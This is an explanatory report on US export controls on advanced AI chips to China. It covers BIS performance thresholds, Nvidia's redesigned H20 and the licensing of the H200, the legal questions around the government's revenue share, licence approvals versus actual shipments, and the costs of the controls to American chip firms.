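# Disputes between the US government and technology companies over keeping advanced AI from rival nations

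## What does the United States restrict, and who has a say?

Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users without a government licence. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and much of the equipment for making them, away from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Their stated purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), is to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including military ones. AI chips are commercial products, but US officials worry about "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using commercial technology for military purposes.

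As of December 2026, Chinese firms can still buy older types of chip, certain chipmaking machines and design tools, some materials and, with a licence, some advanced AI chips. BIS does not currently control AI models themselves. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a licence requirement for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced models, but BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

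The first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies, above all the telecoms maker Huawei. Under President Biden, BIS began restricting whole categories of technology. It limited China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools in 2022, then tightened the limits in 2023 after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had produced weaker versions that fell below them. The second Trump administration has blacklisted more Chinese firms and restricted the renting of computing power, but has also approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for that market, and the much stronger H200.

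### The supply chain

Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying and adding numbers, on a scale that ordinary processors can't handle. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first sold for computer games, does thousands of these calculations at once. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia then turned its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A developer with weaker chips can use more of them, but they need more electricity and floor space and spend more time passing data to one another.

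Only a few companies can make such chips, and the work spans several countries, starting with the equipment makers. ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print circuit patterns with light, while Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States sell machines that lay down and etch away thin layers of material. So Washington cannot cut off the equipment supply alone. On 2 April 2026, two senators and a representative introduced a bill that would tighten the equipment rules and bring allies, particularly the Netherlands and Japan, into line with them, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank.

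Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell finished chips but own no chip factories. They design the circuits with specialised software and send the files to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips. Other firms package the parts together and supply high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. This memory is scarce, and BIS controls it separately. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into computers.

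Most of these computers end up in data centres. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell customers computing time on them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, or DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, use that computing power to train models and sell access to them; some publish their model weights for anyone to download. Google designs chips, rents them out and trains its own models. Capital spending by five big technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026.

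The industry therefore has no single position on export controls. A shipment of chips to Beijing brings in revenue for a chip designer, but it may also equip an American AI developer's competitor and delay a cloud company's own order.

### Measuring a chip

Every export control begins with classification: the seller has to work out whether its product is on the government's list. For AI chips the main test is total processing performance (TPP). BIS set out the current definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

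TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of "multiply-accumulate" operations per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. 2 × MacTOPS is therefore normally the speed printed on the specification sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula multiplies by bit length to put both on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

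If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. BIS uses the chip's speed for "dense" calculations, but brochures often print a figure twice as large, which assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros.

*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The figure for the H20 is 148 trillion. Multiplying each by 16 gives the chip's TPP.

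| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Compared with the main threshold of 4,800 | 3.3 times as high | about half |
| Compared with the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review | about three quarters | about a ninth |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most strictly controlled category. To stop buyers from wiring together many small chips that each fall just under that threshold, BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. A second, less strict category covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

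The H20 falls below all of these limits, some of them narrowly. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with the rules, so when BIS decided in April 2025 to require a licence for it, the agency had to impose that requirement separately.

Also, TPP measures only arithmetic. A chip that computes quickly can still sit idle while it waits for data from memory, and memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it limited TPP to below 21,000 and memory bandwidth to below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

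### From classification to licence

After classifying a chip, the seller must check its destination. Since 19 November 2026, chips in the strictest category have needed a licence for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for countries that BIS lists as national-security or missile-technology concerns. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that a permitted buyer passes the goods on to a forbidden one. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller files reports.

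The seller must also check who the buyer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Ireland, counts as Chinese for this purpose.

Finally there is the question of use. For years a Chinese firm could lawfully rent chips that it could not buy. BIS had taken the view in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that opening. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies with headquarters in China, or in another embargoed country, with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is the equivalent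 of about 758 H200s. (The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has "Super Intelligence" where one would expect "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order prescribes the phrase.)

Needing a licence does not settle whether the seller will get one. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS expects to refuse, and some lawyers regard this as a ban in all but name. Under case-by-case review the outcome is open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions:

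- American customers must not have to wait longer for the same chip.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before the chips leave.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, since companies seldom bother to apply when they expect a refusal.

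Three legal devices carry the controls beyond a plain sale from an American seller to a foreign country.

**The Entity List** names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply with controlled items. Huawei is on it, so an American firm needs a licence to sell Huawei a controlled component, even if it could sell the same component to another Chinese firm without one. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the extension as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension currently runs until 10 January 2027.

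A **deemed export** happens without anything leaving the country. If a chip designer in California shows controlled design technology to a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China. Permanent residents are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

**The foreign direct product rule** extends US controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. After BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, a Taiwanese foundry that used American machines to make a Huawei-designed chip needed the US government's permission, even though neither company was American and the chip never entered the United States.

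### Who decides in Washington

The Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce, and Congress passed much of that authority to the president in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Earlier export control laws lapsed unless Congress renewed them. The 2018 act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a president who disagrees with Congress about chips does not need Congress to renew these powers. Congress can still amend the act. One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by law. Lawmakers can also demand information and summon executives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026.

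The president can overrule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS initially rejected Nvidia's application to sell the H20 in China, but President Trump reversed the decision. The White House can also take over the drafting of rules. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule on remote access as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, this suggests that other parts of the government had been pressing BIS to act.

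BIS handles the daily work of writing rules, processing applications, inspecting foreign buyers and investigating violations. It is a small agency, with 585 funded positions in 2024 according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog. The office that reviews licences and drafts regulations had 218 of them, one more than in 2013, though its workload had grown considerably. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, the lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) report that a series of long-serving officials left during 2025, new regulations slowed and waiting times for sensitive licences rose sharply.

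The Pentagon reviews applications for these licences alongside the departments of State and Energy, but it does not issue the licences. Each department recommends approving, denying or returning an application, and if they disagree the case moves up through a dispute procedure. Officials from the reviewing departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions from a licence without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms.

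The courts can strike down a measure that exceeds the law or the Constitution, but few cases reach them. The 2018 act lets BIS issue rules without first inviting public comment, and it exempts BIS from the statute under which companies usually sue federal agencies. To have standing, a plaintiff must also show that the measure harms it. President Trump approved the H200 sales in return for a 25% payment to the government, which officials collect as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. The act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports. It is uncertain whether the tariff breaks either rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could refuse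 the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders did sue the company in January 2026, but they asked a Delaware court for access to company records and did not challenge the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service reasons that unless someone with standing challenges the arrangement, its survival may depend in practice on how Congress responds.

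## How have the rules on selling AI chips to China changed, and what did companies object to?

The US government first restricted sales of AI chips to China on 26 August 2022, when it told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to send its two most powerful data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100, there. Nvidia warned investors that this put about $400 million of sales in the coming quarter at risk. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule, and a month later Nvidia was selling a chip that complied with it.

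### October 2022: the A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This link speed matters most when developers train a large model on thousands of chips together.

BIS justified the rule on military and human rights grounds, saying China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

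The A100 only just reached the limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, left the chip's computing speed unchanged and sold it in China as the A800. It then slowed the links of the much faster H100 to make the H800. The slower links would hardly affect a customer running a model on a few chips, but they would slow down training across thousands. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's processors.

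The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, at first accepted the security aim and asked for narrow rules coordinated with allies. In July 2023, with a second round of restrictions on the way, it asked the administration to assess the effects of the existing rules with industry and outside experts before adding any more.

### October 2023: the H20

BIS went ahead on 17 October 2023. It replaced the link-speed limit with the present tests of TPP and performance density, so companies could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's links. The A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, now needed licences. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090, with a TPP just under 4,800. The industry association objected that broad controls not shared by other countries would push foreign customers towards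 other suppliers.

Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. Its arithmetic speed was about 85% lower than the H100's, but because BIS no longer limited link speed, Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but good for running them, where memory speed matters more.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Licence needed for China since |
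|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | its launch |

Officials regarded these redesigns as evasion. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the 2023 rule would close "pathways to evade our restrictions". That December she warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia described its redesigned chips as compliant. It had said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

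Nvidia was right that it could legally sell the A800, because a chip below the limit needed no licence. Officials objected that the A800 undermined the rule's purpose, since it gave Chinese buyers all of the A100's processing speed, which was most of what BIS had meant to withhold. This is a predictable result of regulating by numerical threshold. Exporters need to know in advance what they may ship, so BIS publishes the threshold, and designers then know exactly how powerful a chip they can sell. BIS can lower the threshold or measure more features, but the rule then starts to cover gaming cards.

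### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia sold the H20 without a licence until April 2025. In the quarter that ended that month, it sold $4.6 billion worth. On 9 April the government told the company that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not limited these features. The government cited the risk that a buyer would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308, which it had also designed for China.

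This time Nvidia had no redesign ready. Jensen Huang said in May that the company could not further weaken Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200. He called the export controls a failure, arguing that they had halved Nvidia's share of the Chinese market and spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

The ban lasted three months. In July, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons: the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to trade talks in which Washington wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets.

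In August President Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales to China as a condition of allowing them, and had settled for 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308.

Nvidia then earned very little revenue from the H20. According to Fortune (2025), the company left the chip out of its forecast for the next quarter, citing "geopolitical issues", though its finance chief, Colette Kress, said sales could reach $5 billion if those issues eased. Nvidia later reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter, 1% of the $5 billion Kress had mentioned. Chinese regulators had summoned the company on 31 July over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and then discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

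### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Earlier exceptions had all covered chips that their designers had weakened for China, but the H200 was the same product that Nvidia sold to Americans.

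The president said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A few weeks before the December decision, Nvidia had said it was "disappointed" that it could not ship Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, to China, TrendForce reported. The decision also excluded Blackwell.

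BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule set ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, which BIS chose to fit closely around existing chips. AMD's MI325X, for example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. In 2022 and 2023, chip companies had instead designed new chips to fit the limits.

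The Bureau of Industry and Security also made it hard to design a new chip for the gap. The summary of the rule restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States. The 50% cap on shipments to China has a similar effect, because the rule counts American sales of the same chip from its launch to the date of the application. If a company has delivered a million units at home, it can send 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. (The introduction to the rule counts products shipped while the binding text counts TPP, but for a single model of chip these come to the same thing.)

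The supply condition covers factories as well as finished chips. The seller must certify that making chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. That is hard to promise when, according to ABC News, manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand.

Other conditions concern the customer:

- The chips must not be for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.
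- The seller must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, or with parent companies there.
- The seller must describe the physical security at the site that receives the chips.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its tenants may pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone whom the application does not name, unless BIS agrees.

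Read literally, the restriction on model weights would stop a company such as Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and publishes open-weight models, from releasing a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

Under the testing condition, the laboratory confirms only that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, and it does not examine the buyer. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, and the seller then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another approved laboratory.

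The rule also treats the same Chinese company differently depending on where the chips are going. An application to send H200s to Alibaba in Beijing can receive case-by-case review, but BIS still presumes it will refuse the same chips for an Alibaba data centre in Singapore.

ArentFox Schiff warns exporters that compliance is burdensome and that they risk certifying something untrue. Much of what the seller must vouch for, such as who will use the chips remotely, is known only to its Chinese customer.

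### Is the government's share legal?

The 15% arrangement met two legal objections as soon as it became public. The first is that the Constitution forbids Congress to tax goods "exported from any State", a ban that the Supreme Court has applied strictly. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports. The charge was a percentage of the cargo's value, which bore little relation to how much the exporter used the harbour, so the Court treated it as a tax rather than a fee for a service. A percentage of chip revenue is open to the same criticism.

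The second objection is based on the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids any fee in connection with "the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. According to press reports at the time, the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences only after Huang met the president and agreed to pay.

The government could have defended the payment as a contract, since the companies had consented to it. A critic would reply that consent means little when a company cannot get a licence without agreeing. The government could also have pointed out that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped directly from there to China is arguably not exported "from any State".

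The White House did not commit to either defence. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15% or more, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

For the H200, the administration turned to a tariff. The Constitution bans taxes on exports but not on imports, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to tax imports that threaten national security. In January 2026 the president used this power to impose a 25% tariff on advanced chips. It covers chips within the same performance thresholds as the BIS rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Chips for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff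 mainly affects chips that will be re-exported to China.

Those chips enter the United States only because of the BIS rule. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) explains that BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States. If Nvidia applied to send an H200 directly from Taiwan to China, BIS would still apply a presumption of denial.

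A challenger could therefore argue that the two measures together amount to a tax on exports, even though the government collects the money when the chip arrives in the US rather than when it leaves. The government's best answer is that a separate law imposes the tariff. The importer owes it on arrival, whether or not BIS grants a licence. President Trump was already calling the payment a tariff when he announced the policy in December 2025, according to ABC News.

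### What has reached China

BIS has approved far more chips than China has let in. The best evidence on approvals is a set of licence records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November 2026 using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. Such records are normally confidential. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

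The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives figures for seven corporate groups, which together account for 572,000 of the chips:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
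| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

Mast's committee objected to some of these customers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the committee highlighted four Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Alibaba and Tencent are among the listed firms that received approvals. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and doesn't prohibit exports, so BIS could approve the sales without breaking its own rule. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling.

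Press reports have raised doubts about how carefully BIS checked. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* finding that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with empty offices and ties to a blacklisted company, to assemble H200 servers.

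An approval is only permission to ship. The tables Mast released date from 11 May 2026 and list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Two months later, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might be able to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prioritize Chinese processors for running their models. The officials could approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The Information first published this account, which appears in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

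The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong fits both governments' rules because it lies outside the mainland but BIS treats it as part of China, so BIS can consider licences for it case by case.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier, according to the same AsiaOne story, so weak demand does not explain why so many chips were in Hong Kong.

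Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of that size. In August Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to 25 October, assuming none would come from data-centre computing chips sold to China. According to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), it ended up selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products there. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, but even the Chinese server price of a year earlier worked out at more than $35,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 70,000 chips.

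The approvals don't match either. At least 300,000 of the 879,000 approved chips were AMD's, so Nvidia had permission in May for at most about 579,000. Perhaps BIS approved more afterwards, Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sold, or Reuters' sources overestimated. The $2.4 billion figure is more reliable because it comes from Nvidia's results. If the 25% tariff applied to the full sale price, the government's share for the quarter would have been about $600 million.

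On 17 November Kress, who was standing in as chief executive after Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had included none in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On the same day Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang, who had said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", was back in charge before the end of November.

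Chinese demand has moved to another product that complies with the limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card. At list price, the orders are worth more than $35 billion, over 14 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October.

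## What do the restrictions cost American firms?

Nvidia's largest single loss from export controls came in spring 2025, when the government began to require a licence to export its H20 chip. Nvidia (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and orders already placed with suppliers. It was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. The charge cut its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3% to 61.0%. Even so, the company made a net profit of $18.8 billion, 26% more than a year earlier.

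Adding these figures together would overstate the loss, because the charge covers the cost of some of the same chips that Nvidia would have sold. The charge was large because Nvidia had built the H20 for China alone. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that the chip "does not have a market outside of China" and that the government had allowed no time to sell the stock, according to AllMind's transcript, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. A quarter later, however, Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of the chips to a customer outside China, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet.

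### Nvidia's China business

Nvidia's sales in China and Hong Kong were $7.1 billion, or 26% of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2022, before the controls. Three years later, under the controls, they had risen to $17.1 billion but made up only 13% of revenue, because sales everywhere else had grown almost sixfold.

These figures depend on where Nvidia sends its invoices, which can differ from where the chips go. In one quarter of 2025, it billed $10.1 billion to Singapore, but products billed there are "almost always shipped elsewhere", according to its stock filing, as quoted by Fortune.

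Jensen Huang has described a much steeper fall in AI chips alone, putting Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 95% before the controls, 50% in May 2025 and zero that October. But by October Washington was licensing the H20 again, and Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it. Kress said in November that large orders had not arrived because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). American rules therefore account for only part of what Nvidia has lost in China since July 2025.

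China now hardly affects Nvidia's results. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and licensed sales of Hopper chips to China made up $2.4 billion of that, or about 2%. Revenue beat the company's forecast, which had excluded China, by $7.8 billion, and sales to China account for less than a third of the difference. In the previous quarter, licensed sales to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue and lowered the company's overall profit margin, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

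Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, again assuming none from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A year ago, Kress was still warning analysts that Nvidia needed access to China to remain competitive (Fortune, 2025). The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, has since said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

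### AMD and the equipment makers

AMD recorded about $800 million in charges on its MI308 chip in 2025 and expected the licence requirement to cost it $1.5 billion in sales that year. But in the last quarter of 2025, it sold about $390 million worth of MI308s to China and reversed $360 million of the earlier charges.

The equipment makers depend more heavily on China. Applied Materials and Lam Research sell deposition and etching machines, and KLA sells machines that inspect the results. After the October 2022 rule, Applied warned that it could lose up to $2.5 billion of sales in its next financial year. Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA $600 million to $900 million.

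| Share of revenue from China | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 26% | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

(Nvidia's financial year ends in January, Lam's and KLA's in June and Applied's in October, so fiscal 2022 shows each company before the rule had much effect.)

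China's share of sales dipped at all three equipment makers and then rose well above its starting point. Chinese chipmakers bought many machines for older kinds of chip, which the rules still allowed, and many stocked up in case the rules tightened. Applied had warned of losing $2.5 billion in sales, but its Chinese revenue was $7.2 billion in both fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, and $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024. The companies may still have lost the sales they warned of, since Chinese plants might otherwise have bought advanced machines as well.

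Some costs disappear when the government suspends a restriction. Applied Materials expected to lose $600 million in fiscal 2026 after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to listed firms' subsidiaries, but BIS suspended the extension after about six weeks.

### What economists have measured

Company filings cover only the firms that choose to report a loss, and those firms estimate the loss themselves. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva tried to measure the effect more broadly in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used a database of supply relationships to find American firms that sold to Chinese companies BIS had added to its lists, then compared them with similar firms that did not sell to those companies.

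Around the announcement of a restriction, affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market's movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion. Affected suppliers later had lower profits, employed fewer people and borrowed less from banks.

The study also found that the suppliers afterwards became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those that BIS had not restricted. They did not make up for the lost customers by finding new partners at home or in friendly countries.

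The $130 billion figure is a one-off change in what investors thought the companies were worth, so it should not be compared with a year's sales. Much of it also reflects the size of the companies, since a small percentage fall in the value of a very large firm amounts to billions of dollars. The comparison with unaffected suppliers makes it more likely that the restrictions caused the losses, although firms that sell to blacklisted Chinese technology companies may differ from other exporters in ways the study could not account for. The study mostly covers restrictions on named Chinese customers in years before the boom in AI spending, so it is of little use for estimating what Nvidia lost from the later limits on whole categories of chips.

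In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, modelled a complete end to American chip sales to China. It estimated that US firms would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research spending by $14 billion, or 24%. That cut is 18% of the lost sales, about the share of revenue that American chip companies normally spend on research. The estimate therefore shows what would happen if research spending fell in proportion to sales, but it isn't evidence that research spending would fall that way.

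American companies' share of the world chip market did not fall as a 2020 study had predicted. The study, by the Boston Consulting Group for the Semiconductor Industry Association, predicted that the share would fall from 48% to about 40% within three to five years if the restrictions of the time stayed in place, and to about 30% if the United States cut off Chinese customers completely. The government then tightened the restrictions without imposing a complete ban, and in 2024 the association still put the American share at about half. This does not prove that the restrictions were harmless, because the study did not foresee how much the rest of the world would spend on AI chips, and American firms might have had an even larger share without the restrictions.

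### Would lost sales mean less research?

The industry argues that designing a chip costs billions of dollars before the first sale, and that each sale helps pay for the next design. In this view, if Washington closes a large market, American companies have less to spend on research while their competitors earn the money instead, and the American lead shrinks over several generations of chips.

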